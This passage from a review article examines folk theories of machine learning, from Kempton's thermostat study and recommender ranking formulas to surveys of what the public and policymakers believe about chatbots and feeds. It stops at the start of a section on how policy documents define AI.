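# Folk theories of machine learning among policymakers and their effect on AI oversight

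## Folk theories, and how machine learning systems work

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works, which a person uses to make sense of the system and act on it. People hold folk theories about the weather, the economy, the devices in their homes and machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software derives its behaviour from data. Policymakers (the legislators, aides, ministers, civil servants and regulators who shape or apply rules) also hold them, as do auditors, who check AI systems against a standard and report the result. A legislator who thinks of a social media feed as a list of written rules may order the company to publish the list. A regulator who thinks of a chatbot as a database may order its maker to delete an entry. Oversight of AI, meaning the rules and practices meant to detect, prevent or correct harm, depends partly on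 these theories. It is harder to establish how much damage mistaken theories do, because weak rules can also result from lobbying, legal limits or understaffed agencies.

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) described a theory as "folk" if a social group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience or from one another. It counts as a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, yield predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theories with institutionalised ones, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) instead uses "folk" for a kind of explanation, whatever the training of the person who gives it, so a researcher or an official can hold a technical account and an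 informal one at once. Lin's usage is better suited to discussing policymakers because, under it, experts can hold folk theories and folk theories can be right.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do. The term overlaps with "folk theory", but roughly, a folk theory is an explanation that circulates among people, and a mental model is one person's version of it. A misconception is a belief about a system that leads someone to predict its behaviour wrongly. People can be wrong about a mechanism and still predict well enough for their purposes, as Kempton found when he asked people about their heating.

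### Two theories of the thermostat

Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy use in general, then held eight longer interviews, with 12 people in all, about comfort and thermostats. He found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it near the setting. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a car's accelerator, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. A well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill fully held the valve theory, and said he might turn the dial up high to warm a cold house quickly. Engineers side with the feedback theory, since the switch inside a thermostat is either on or off and cannot control the rate of heating.

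Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, based on his own interviews, a study of 38 houses in Wales and an unpublished survey of 43 students in Massachusetts. The range is a rough guess because the samples were so small. Kempton also suspected that most people mixed the two theories.

People who hold the valve theory do well in many ordinary situations. They expect a house to cool when the weather does, so they turn up the heat. This helps in many houses because draughts and uneven heating chill some rooms on cold days, even though the feedback theory suggests that changing the setting is pointless. They also expect a high setting to warm them sooner. The air reaches a given temperature no faster, but someone who has just come in from the cold feels comfortable earlier if the air overshoots for a while, because the walls and furniture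 are still cold. They are also right that a lower setting burns less fuel, but for a different reason than they think: a cooler house loses less heat through its shell.

One informant's husband reasoned from the better theory and got this last point wrong. He understood the thermostat but had no theory of heat loss, so he argued that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would use up the savings warming the house again.

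The valve theory has drawbacks too. It encourages constant adjustment, and anyone who turns the dial up and forgets about it wastes fuel. Kempton left open whether persuading people to abandon the theory would save fuel overall, since some might then stop turning the heat down at night and lose far more than they gained. He concluded that a theory good for designing thermostats may be a poor one for using them, and that public policy should judge a folk theory by whether it serves the people who hold it. That test is stricter for policymakers, because they need a theory that helps them write or enforce rules. A legislator can use a chatbot for years without trouble while misunderstanding it in ways that would lead to an unworkable statute.

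Kempton's study also shows how hard it is to find out what people believe. He had hourly thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey, and in one of them somebody moved the dial almost every waking hour, as a believer in the valve theory might. But he had no interviews with the residents, and he conceded that a quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. Behaviour can also be too sparse to interpret. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of records from 47 flats and classed about a quarter of the households as hardly touching the controls.

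Interviews have a different weakness, because a question can lead someone to form the belief the interviewer is looking for. When Bill tried to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night, he worked out a partial feedback theory on the spot. Seven months later he told Kempton that the questioning had forced the idea on him and that he had since forgotten it. Surveys of officials' beliefs about AI run the same risk.

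### From training procedure to deployed system

Judging beliefs about machine learning requires a correct account to compare them with, and a short one is enough. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, an article on how governments might regulate AI, start from ordinary programming, in which a person writes rules and the computer applies them to each input. In machine learning, a person writes a training procedure, which produces the rules from data. These rules take the form of numbers, called the model's weights, which determine its outputs.

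Hadfield and Clark give a small example. A bank has records of past borrowers, with each one's age, gender and credit score, and wants to predict whether a new applicant will repay. It tells the computer to fit a linear regression:

predicted chance of repayment = constant + (a × age) + (b × gender) + (c × credit score)

The programmer chose the form of this equation and the goal of matching the records as closely as possible. The constant and the values of a, b and c came from the data. The model has only four numbers, so anyone can see how it will behave, and the bank can change b if it turns out to penalise women. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions or even trillions of weights. Even with access to all these numbers, people struggle to explain a given output or to change one behaviour without disturbing others.

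Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Later stages use example answers and human preferences to make the model more helpful and more cautious. As Lin stresses, these stages alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. When training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

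A machine learning model's behavior depends more on its training data than on its code. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote of recommendation software that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm (*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Someone who read only the training code would therefore miss most of what makes a model behave as it does.

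Most people use a model only as part of a deployed system, which also includes instructions, tools, stored data, filters and an interface. A company can change any of these other parts without changing the model's weights.

### Lin's four distinctions

Lin uses four distinctions to sort six common misconceptions about language models. The article is a conceptual argument with no new data, but the distinctions follow from how companies build these products, and each one changes what a regulator or auditor should ask.

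The first distinction is between the training objective and the deployed system. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, but a product built on the model can do more than finish sentences, because software around the model can treat its output as a command, run a search or a program, and feed the result back in as new text. Lin cites a test of factual questions in which software supplied search results to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Its accuracy improved by between 32.6% and 49.0%, with no change to the model itself.

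DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training also put some of the censorship into the weights, and independent groups later removed much of it by further training. An auditor who tested only the app could not tell how much of the censorship came from the filters and how much from the weights.

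Lin next distinguishes the learned distribution from a single output. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the system picks one, often with some randomness that the operator can adjust, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a system gives a dangerous reply to some prompt 1% of the time. A tester who tries the prompt once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, and even 20 independent tries have only about an 18% chance of producing at least one bad reply. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and take one alarming screenshot for the system's usual behaviour.

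"Memory" covers three things in these products. Some information is stored in the weights, as a compressed and incomplete trace of the training data. Some is in the context, the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation so far. The rest is in external storage such as logs, user profiles and document collections, from which the product copies selected pieces into the context. If a user types a home address into a chatbot, the address enters the context. The company may also save it in a log or a profile, and the chatbot can then repeat it weeks later. The weights don't change unless the company uses its logs to train a later version. Asking whether "the AI" remembers the address therefore combines three questions that have different answers and call for different safeguards.

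The remaining distinction, between competence and agency, is the most open to dispute. Competence is the ability to do a task reliably. Agency, in Lin's sense, involves beliefs, desires and intentions, words Lin would reserve for carefully specified functions. On this view, current systems are highly competent but have no unified beliefs or intentions. Lin states this without qualification when setting out the model but concedes at the end that the framework does not settle whether language models understand or have agency. The practical advice in either case is to find out which tasks a system performs reliably and not to infer a mind from fluent prose. A Canadian tribunal took a similar position in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where a customer had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible and held the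 airline liable.

### How a recommender ranks posts

Much of the regulation of machine learning concerns recommender systems, which predict how a user will respond to each available item and rank the items accordingly. Those that rank by expected engagement share a simple core:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Here, a "weight" is a number that the company's staff choose to express how much they value an action, such as a like, a reply or a complaint. These weights are different from the weights inside a model, which are set during training. The probabilities come from a trained model, which estimates how likely a particular user is to take each action on a given post.

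Suppose a platform is ranking two posts for one user and weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10. The model predicts a 0.10 chance that the user will like post A and a 0.02 chance that they will reply to it. For post B, the predicted chances are 0.20 and 0.005.

Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.30

Post B: (1 × 0.20) + (10 × 0.005) = 0.25

Post A goes first, although the user is twice as likely to like post B. If the staff cut the weight of a reply to 5, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.225, so the order reverses with no retraining. The order can also reverse for another user without anyone at the company deciding that it should. With the original weights, a second user whose chance of replying to A is 0.01, and whose other probabilities are the same, sees B first because A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.25.

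X, formerly Twitter, describes its main feed much as in this example. A model predicts engagement probabilities, and a final score combines them by weight. In August 2026 the company published the action weights it was using. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report whose title means "copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the same one-to-ten ratio as in the example. Other parts of the system also affect the result. For instance, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, and it removes posts more than 48 hours old before ranking begins.

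Companies often revise action weights. When Twitter first released its formula in March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code, reported in the post *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 in August to 0.708 by December 2026.

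Within a day of the August release, readers also began to spread the mistaken claim that one report wipes out 468 likes. They had correctly read in the published code that a report, a user's complaint about a post, has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. But the formula multiplies each weight by a predicted probability, not by a count of clicks, as X's developers clarified in a note added on 14 August. Antipov explains that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a small weight would have had no effect on the score. For a viewer with a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

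## What the public believes about feeds and chatbots

The readers who misjudged X's action weights could at least read the published code. Most people see only what appears on their screens, and for more than a decade researchers have asked them how they interpret it. The early studies covered Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see when they open the site. Later studies covered music and video recommendations, and the most recent cover chatbots. Legislators and auditors use these products too, but they may not share the public's beliefs about them.

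### How researchers find out what people believe

Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which let people explain their reasoning at length. The samples are small, and an interviewer's question can suggest a theory to the participant, as Kempton's did with Bill. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues tried to guard against this when they interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018). If a participant asked whether an idea was right, the interviewer replied that the researchers did not know.

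They also gave participants a card-sorting task. The interviewer wrote the factors each participant had mentioned on index cards, and the participant arranged them to show how the platform selected an audience for their posts. Most people produced a ranked list or a rough flowchart. The interviewer then offered more cards, with factors from earlier research such as location and trending topics, and let the participant revise the arrangement. Arranging cards or drawing makes people specify how the parts of their theory fit together, but offering new cards also suggests factors to them. One participant used three times as many factors after seeing the new cards, and the exercise cannot show whether that person had ever thought of them before.

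In a think-aloud task, people describe what they notice while they use a system. This records their ideas before they have had time to make them more coherent, although using a system under observation is not much like using it at home.

Surveys reach far more people. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then looked for shared theories in two further samples of more than 1,500 each, using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to occur together. People can give a metaphor quickly, but the same metaphor may stand for several different explanations. Multiple-choice questions are quicker still, but people choose among theories the researcher wrote, so the researcher can't tell a guess from a belief.

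Some researchers study people's beliefs about algorithms without asking about them. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by DeVito that used public tweets about the arrival of a filtering algorithm on Twitter. Tweets contain theories that no interviewer prompted, but only from people who cared enough to post. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,536 messages from the chat histories of 36 undergraduates. Such logs show what people did over many months, but researchers have to infer why, as with Kempton's thermostat records.

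### Facebook users in 2015

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They set quotas so that the group roughly matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income, although 21 of the 40 worked or studied at the local university. They asked each person whether a story would appear in their News Feed if a friend posted it for all her friends to see. Twenty-five people (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. They thought they missed posts because they had scrolled past them or logged in too rarely.

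Some participants had drawn conclusions about their friends from not seeing their posts. When the researchers showed participants everything their friends had posted, seven discovered that people they thought were not posting had been. A few had assumed that a friend had left Facebook. The paper's title comes from a woman who had never seen a post from one acquaintance and had concluded that they were not close.

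The other 15 knew about the filtering, and most had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared in their feeds. One of them, with about 900 friends, felt that only 30 or so ever appeared. Seven reasoned that Facebook held far too much material for anyone to read, so something must be filtering it. Only three had heard about the filtering from other people or the news.

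People who knew about the filter opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for those who did not. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they pointed to Facebook's figures on how many people each post had reached. All six who had never used the feed's settings were unaware. Neither years on Facebook nor number of friends made a noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people have to engage actively with an algorithm to learn that it exists, and that exposure to its output is not enough. The data would also fit the reverse explanation, since someone who already knows about a filter has a reason to look for its settings.

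In the same year, Rader and Gray analysed written answers to a survey question about whether News Feed showed every post by a user's friends. They found six beliefs, which Alvarado and colleagues summarise. Some people thought that the feed left nothing out, and others that posts were missing because friends had restricted who could see them. Some believed that the feed would not show them what they preferred unless they stepped in, while others blamed it for particular posts they had missed. The rest had noticed patterns they did not expect, or speculated that an algorithm filtered posts. Some of Eslami's interviewees also thought that friends were restricting their posts, so this belief was probably not limited to one sample.

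Eslami's participants had described their theories aloud as they looked through their unfiltered feeds, and the researchers saved most of this material for later work. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016) reports ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. The 2015 paper already describes some. One person believed that a picture posted without a comment was less likely to reach friends, and another that a new person appeared whenever they unfollowed someone. People acted on these ideas. One ignored certain friends to see less of them, and a few commented on their own posts to spread them further. Eslami and colleagues also cite earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked commercial keywords higher.

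### Where the theories come from

DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 25 of whom had built their theories at least partly from what they saw on the platform. An exchange student in the United States noticed that Instagram did not put posts from friends there ahead of posts from friends in Singapore, and ruled out location as a factor. Another participant saw that each Facebook post had a button for hiding similar content, and concluded that a post's content must affect its ranking. A third reasoned that Instagram must put celebrities at the top because it profits from them.

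Half the participants combined such observations with information from other sources, mostly friends, partners and the press. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and became convinced when told so by a boyfriend, who had read it in a post on the discussion site Reddit. Two sources can therefore seem to confirm each other when there is little evidence for either, and the same could happen to an official who hears a claim from a colleague and then reads it in a newspaper.

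The people who relied only on the platform all scored above the group's average on a test of web skills, and those who relied only on outside sources all scored below it. DeVito and colleagues also judged how firmly each person held their theory, based on what they said and how they treated the extra cards. They classed 17 theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify three. The people with rigid theories tended to trust their own observations and build long inferences on them, with little influence from others. All the participants were between 19 and 25 and had some connection to one American university, so the proportions are weak evidence about the wider public. Some participants may also have rearranged their cards in the laboratory out of politeness, without changing their theory.

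### Listeners and viewers

According to Alvarado and colleagues, Siles and colleagues found two main folk theories among Spotify users. In one, Spotify is a social being that watches its listeners and makes recommendations from what it learns. In the other, it is a computing machine that users train. The theories differ more in attitude than in content, because both correctly assume that recommendations depend on records of what people play. But someone who feels watched may want limits on data collection, while someone who thinks of training a machine may want better controls for training it.

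Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany who watched YouTube but never posted videos. They were between 37 and 60, well educated and without formal training in computing. Unlike most of the Facebook users studied in 2015, they generally knew that the site had a recommendation system, though the two groups are too small and too different to establish a trend. They had a limited understanding of how the system worked, and none of them distinguished between techniques such as neural networks and simpler ways of matching viewers to videos.

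The viewers attributed the recommendations they received to their own past actions, to other users, to the algorithm and to the company. Earlier studies of users' beliefs had not explored the company's part. Beliefs about the company matter for regulation because a person who thinks that an algorithm alone decides what to show may not see anyone to hold responsible. The viewers were right to include the company, because its staff choose the goals of a ranking system and, in systems like X's, the weight given to each user action.

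People who make videos for a living also describe the algorithm as a character, though they have more reason to study it. Alvarado and colleagues cite interviews in which YouTube creators pictured it as an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they must bribe, or a drug dealer who keeps viewers hooked.

### When users get feeds right

Researchers can seldom tell whether these theories are true, because companies publish only fragments of how their systems work. Alvarado and colleagues gave this as a reason for studying "beliefs" instead of the accuracy of mental models. But some theories match methods that computer scientists have described publicly. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students, half of them from computing and related fields. A student from outside those fields explained that if many people who buy a hammock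 also buy a sleeping bag, a shop might recommend the sleeping bag to the next person who buys a hammock.

This is a fair account of collaborative filtering, a family of methods that recommend items based on other users' behaviour. Suppose 200 customers have bought a hammock and 60 of them (30%) have also bought a sleeping bag, while 2% of all customers have bought one. A hammock buyer is then 15 times as likely as the average customer to have bought a sleeping bag, and the shop can use that fact without knowing anything about camping. An early version of YouTube's recommender, which engineers described in 2010, counted how often the same person watched two videos within 24 hours.

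The students knew much less about how recommendations affect the people whose work or products are recommended, such as musicians and sellers. Very few had wondered whether a recommender treated these people fairly, although many thought fairness mattered once the interviewer raised it.

Large groups can test their theories more thoroughly than individuals. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years observing 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who direct huge numbers of fans in campaigns to raise the visibility of pop stars. Such campaigns have worked well enough to make companies change their products. In December 2020 Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, moved entertainment to a separate trending list after fans had repeatedly manipulated the main one. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which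 fans had used to push songs up its rankings. The fans had correctly worked out which actions counted and, as with the valve theory of the thermostat, did not need to understand the rest of the mechanism.

Research on fans often uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" instead of "folk theory". An imaginary includes how people explain algorithms, what they feel about them, and what they expect of them. The term also draws attention to how people act on what they imagine and so produce data that changes the rankings. If enough users comment more because they believe comments matter, the system learns from a different set of comments. This makes the concept useful for studying culture, but less useful for asking whether a rule rests on a mistake, because feelings and hopes are not predictions that could turn out wrong.

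### What Americans think chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI. They weighted the sample to represent the country and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the full data, which the organisers made public.

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Fewer (39%) correctly answered that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for writing and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

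The survey also asked what an AI system does when someone asks it a question. Only 28% said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, while 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% believed that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% believed that a human in the background writes each answer.

These four shares add up to 100%, so there is no separate share for people who had no idea. Random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time, so the 28% who answered correctly may include few who knew the answer. The database answer's lead is too large to be due to chance. That answer may also be a little less wrong than it looks, because a chatbot with web search does look things up before it writes, and some respondents may have seen one do so. Lin cites user studies in which people also confused generating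 text with searching for it.

Using chatbots did not help people answer correctly, as only 27% of regular users did so and 44% chose the database. About half of all respondents (51%) knew that AI systems can make things up. Non-users did slightly better than users on this question (52% to 49%), but the gap is too small to mean much. Frequent users did do better on the question about how AI systems learn to write, as did college graduates and young people.

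Heavy users of Facebook in 2015, by contrast, were the most likely to know that it filtered their feeds, possibly because users could visit a friend's page and find posts that the feed had left out. A chatbot's fluent answer offers fewer clues to how the software produced it. The blog post suggests that people who hold the database theory will trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but the analysis does not compare how much people with different theories trust chatbots.

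### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin groups common beliefs about language models into six misconceptions and finds some truth in each. Two of the six are pairs of opposite errors.

| Belief | What is right in it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token | A product with search, tools and further training can do far more than finish sentences |
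| Its output is the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the model to common patterns in its data | Bland answers often come from a company's settings, and other settings or prompts give other results |
| It only repeats its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Use does not change the weights, but a product may keep logs and profiles | What a product retains depends on where the company stores information and for how long |
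| Safety training is a removable filter over a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the weights themselves, and the training data were never neutral |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models perform many tasks well without a human-like mind | Neither fluent prose nor the method of training settles what a system can reliably do |

Several of these beliefs began as careful arguments by experts. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of large models that covered topics such as the origins of their data and the harms of human-like text. "A blurry JPEG" of the web was an analogy with image compression, which discards detail to make a file smaller. Lin argues that such phrases become folk theories when people detach them from their original purpose and treat them as complete accounts. A policymaker can therefore pick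 up a misconception from a reputable source.

The autocomplete belief has the least support from the evidence. Lin cites GeneGPT, which let a language model query public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The belief about averages has more support. In one study that Lin cites, readers judged individual stories written with AI help to be more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. But AlphaEvolve, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, improved on the best known solutions to several of 67 mathematical problems. How similar the outputs are seems to depend on how people use a model and select from what it produces.

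Lin classifies beliefs but does not estimate how many people hold each one. Comparing this classification with the Searchlight survey shows how hard it is to write a good test of understanding. The survey's correct answer, that AI guesses the next words, is also the true part of Lin's autocomplete misconception. A respondent could therefore answer correctly and still badly underrate what a chatbot with tools can do.

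### Autonomy and sentience

Many people wonder whether a chatbot has a mind, as well as how it works. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated two ideas that stories about AI usually combine: autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. After three pilot studies, they ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people in all. Participants read a description of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, then gave their reactions.

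Describing the AI as sentient did more than describing it as autonomous to make people attribute thought and emotion to it and give moral weight to AI in general. Describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. People were also more likely to assume that a sentient AI was autonomous than that an autonomous AI was sentient.

Describing AI as autonomous or sentient changed how people saw it, but the description of autonomy had no effect on their policy views, and the description of sentience had inconsistent effects. This gives some reason to doubt that a change in beliefs will produce a change in rules. The experiments do not show how often people attribute minds to real products, because the researchers supplied the attributes.

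A study by Rapp and others, which Ammari and colleagues describe, is closer to ordinary use. When ChatGPT produced nonsense, people with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, and some came away with a general fear of AI. Experience improved people's theories here, unlike in the Searchlight survey, perhaps because people can learn from a failure they can see.

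Ammari and colleagues found that an apology from ChatGPT predicted a student's return the following week more strongly than any task it completed. They attribute this to people's tendency to apply social rules to computers, including the rule that admitting a mistake earns goodwill. But apologies usually follow complaints, and students who complain may already be the most committed users.

People can also defer to software without thinking that it has a mind. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, recount earlier research on KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts. Some users accepted its assessment of their personality over their own. In other experiments, people rated even random output as moderately accurate.

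### Beliefs that recur

Although feeds and chatbots work differently, people often mistakenly assume that both just pass on something that already exists. The unaware Facebook users thought the feed showed all their friends' posts, and almost half of the Searchlight respondents thought a chatbot was a database. Both groups overlooked the role of prediction in determining what appears on the screen.

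Others recognize that a process is at work but think a person wrote out its rules. One of Eslami's participants thought a post had to collect a certain number of likes or comments before Facebook would show it more widely. A third of the Searchlight respondents thought programmers had written the rules AI follows when it writes. The readers who took X's action weights to mean a fixed penalty for each report reasoned similarly.

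The theory that the system is a watchful social being also recurs, both among Spotify listeners and among novices who saw intention in ChatGPT's nonsense. The theory is exaggerated, but it reflects the fact that companies collect data about their users and decide how to use that data.

The belief that a system learns from its user is largely right for recommenders, which base their predictions on what each person has watched, played or liked. It is less reliable for chatbots, whose weights stay fixed during use. Someone who has taught Spotify to stop suggesting a band may wrongly expect a chatbot to learn from a correction in the same way.

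## What legislators, officials and regulators believe

Writers on AI policy often assume that lawmakers do not understand the technology. In *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, a review of laws and standards, DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) start from the premise that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether an AI product is safe or needs oversight. They give this as a reason for writing a guide but do not try to measure it.

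Few people have tried to find out what policymakers believe about how machine learning works. Studies of people's views on AI measure four things that are easy to confuse. An attitude is what someone wants or fears, such as support for regulating AI. Self-rated knowledge is how well informed people say they are. Choice of words is how they define or describe AI in a document, a speech or an interview. Tested understanding is whether they can answer factual questions correctly. A senator could favour strict rules for chatbots, feel well informed and speak fluently about neural networks, and still believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Only a test would reliably reveal that misconception, and the research on policymakers lacks such tests.

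### What officials want and fear

Most of the evidence concerns attitudes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples and obtained 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

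The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Officials also became more pessimistic about the effects of AI up to 2100. The share expecting a positive overall effect fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting a negative one rose from 35% to 55%.

Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT probably contributed to the change, but they cannot rule out other events. They did not ask officials in either year how AI works, so the officials may have changed their minds about regulation without learning anything about the technology. Many of the other questions asked for forecasts, which show what worries people but cannot be checked yet. Across both surveys, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% expected more misinformation.

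State legislators held similar views before ChatGPT appeared. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports an online survey completed by 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Of those who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI at once and 73% saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties disagreed more about some uses than others. Among the Democrats, 51% thought that the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of the Republicans. For personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%.

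The researchers had emailed 7,355 legislators, so fewer than 2% of offices replied. The legislators whose offices replied were close to the national average in sex and length of service, though 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% nationally. These offices may still have been unusually interested in AI. The questionnaire also opened with a definition of AI and examples, so some respondents may have been reacting to a description they had just read.

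In a more recent and even smaller poll, reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered six questions in March 2026. Most used AI in their legislative work, and only 3% thought people should avoid it, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation, compared with 28% and 40% of Republicans. These percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% would be one person. Using AI does not show that the legislators understand it, since regular chatbot users did no better than other people in the Searchlight survey.

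British MPs' views of AI depend heavily on what it is used for. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes a YouGov poll of more than 100 MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Most (57%) were comfortable with AI filtering email for spam or fraud, but only 30% were comfortable with it making decisions about harmful content, and 38% were uncomfortable. The software does a similar job in both cases, sorting messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The MPs may have been weighing the stakes of a mistake, which is reasonable and requires no theory of how the filter works.

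### Confidence and tested knowledge

Just over half of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Officials who expect to leave AI to someone else have little reason to study it, so their lack of confidence may not be typical of the people who write AI rules.

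Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators how much they had heard about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a lot". The question measures exposure more than knowledge. A legislator who had read dozens of articles calling language models autocomplete could accurately answer "a lot" and still be wrong about what a chatbot with search and other tools can do.

No published study appears to have tested legislators or regulators on facts about machine learning. The nearest thing is a three-question statistics test that the polling firm Savanta ComRes gave to 101 British MPs for the Royal Statistical Society in the winter of 2021–22, which Masters reports in *Behind the numbers*. Savanta (2022) describes the group as representative of the House of Commons by party and region. In a companion article, Masters reports how 2,001 adults answered when another firm asked them the same questions.

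| Question | Correct answer | MPs who were right | UK adults who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of two heads from two tosses of a fair coin? | 25% | 52% | 25% |
| What are the mean and mode of the dice rolls 1, 3, 4, 1 and 6? | 3 and 1 | 64% and 63% | about 25% |
| A test gives a positive result to one in 1,000 people without a virus. You test positive. How likely are you to have it? | Not enough information to know | 16% | 15% |

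The virus question is the most relevant to AI. The answer depends on how common the virus is and how many infected people the test misses. If the test misses none and 1% of a population of 100,000 has the virus, it correctly identifies 1,000 people and wrongly flags about 99, so someone who tests positive has a 91% chance of being infected. If only 0.01% has the virus, the same test finds 10 infected people and wrongly flags about 100, so the chance falls to 9%.

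The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for fraud. Carter notes that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine learning model since 2021 to flag suspicious claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. An MP who knows only how often the model wrongly flags an honest claimant cannot tell how many of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

MPs did much better than the public on the easier questions and about the same on the coin question. They are more likely than the average adult to have a degree, which could explain the difference. They also answered online, where they could have looked something up or asked an assistant. In 2011, interviewers questioned 97 MPs face to face, and 40% answered the coin question correctly. The apparent improvement to 52% might be due to the change of method, or to chance, since Masters gives overlapping plausible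 ranges of 30% to 51% for the earlier figure and 41% to 61% for the later one.

The 2011 poll also suggests that self-ratings can be unreliable. About three-quarters of the MPs said they felt confident with numbers, according to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, but most got the coin question wrong. If confidence is as poor a guide to knowledge of AI, many of the 30% of American local officials who felt adequately informed may not have been, and some of the others may have known more than they thought.

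### How policy documents define AI

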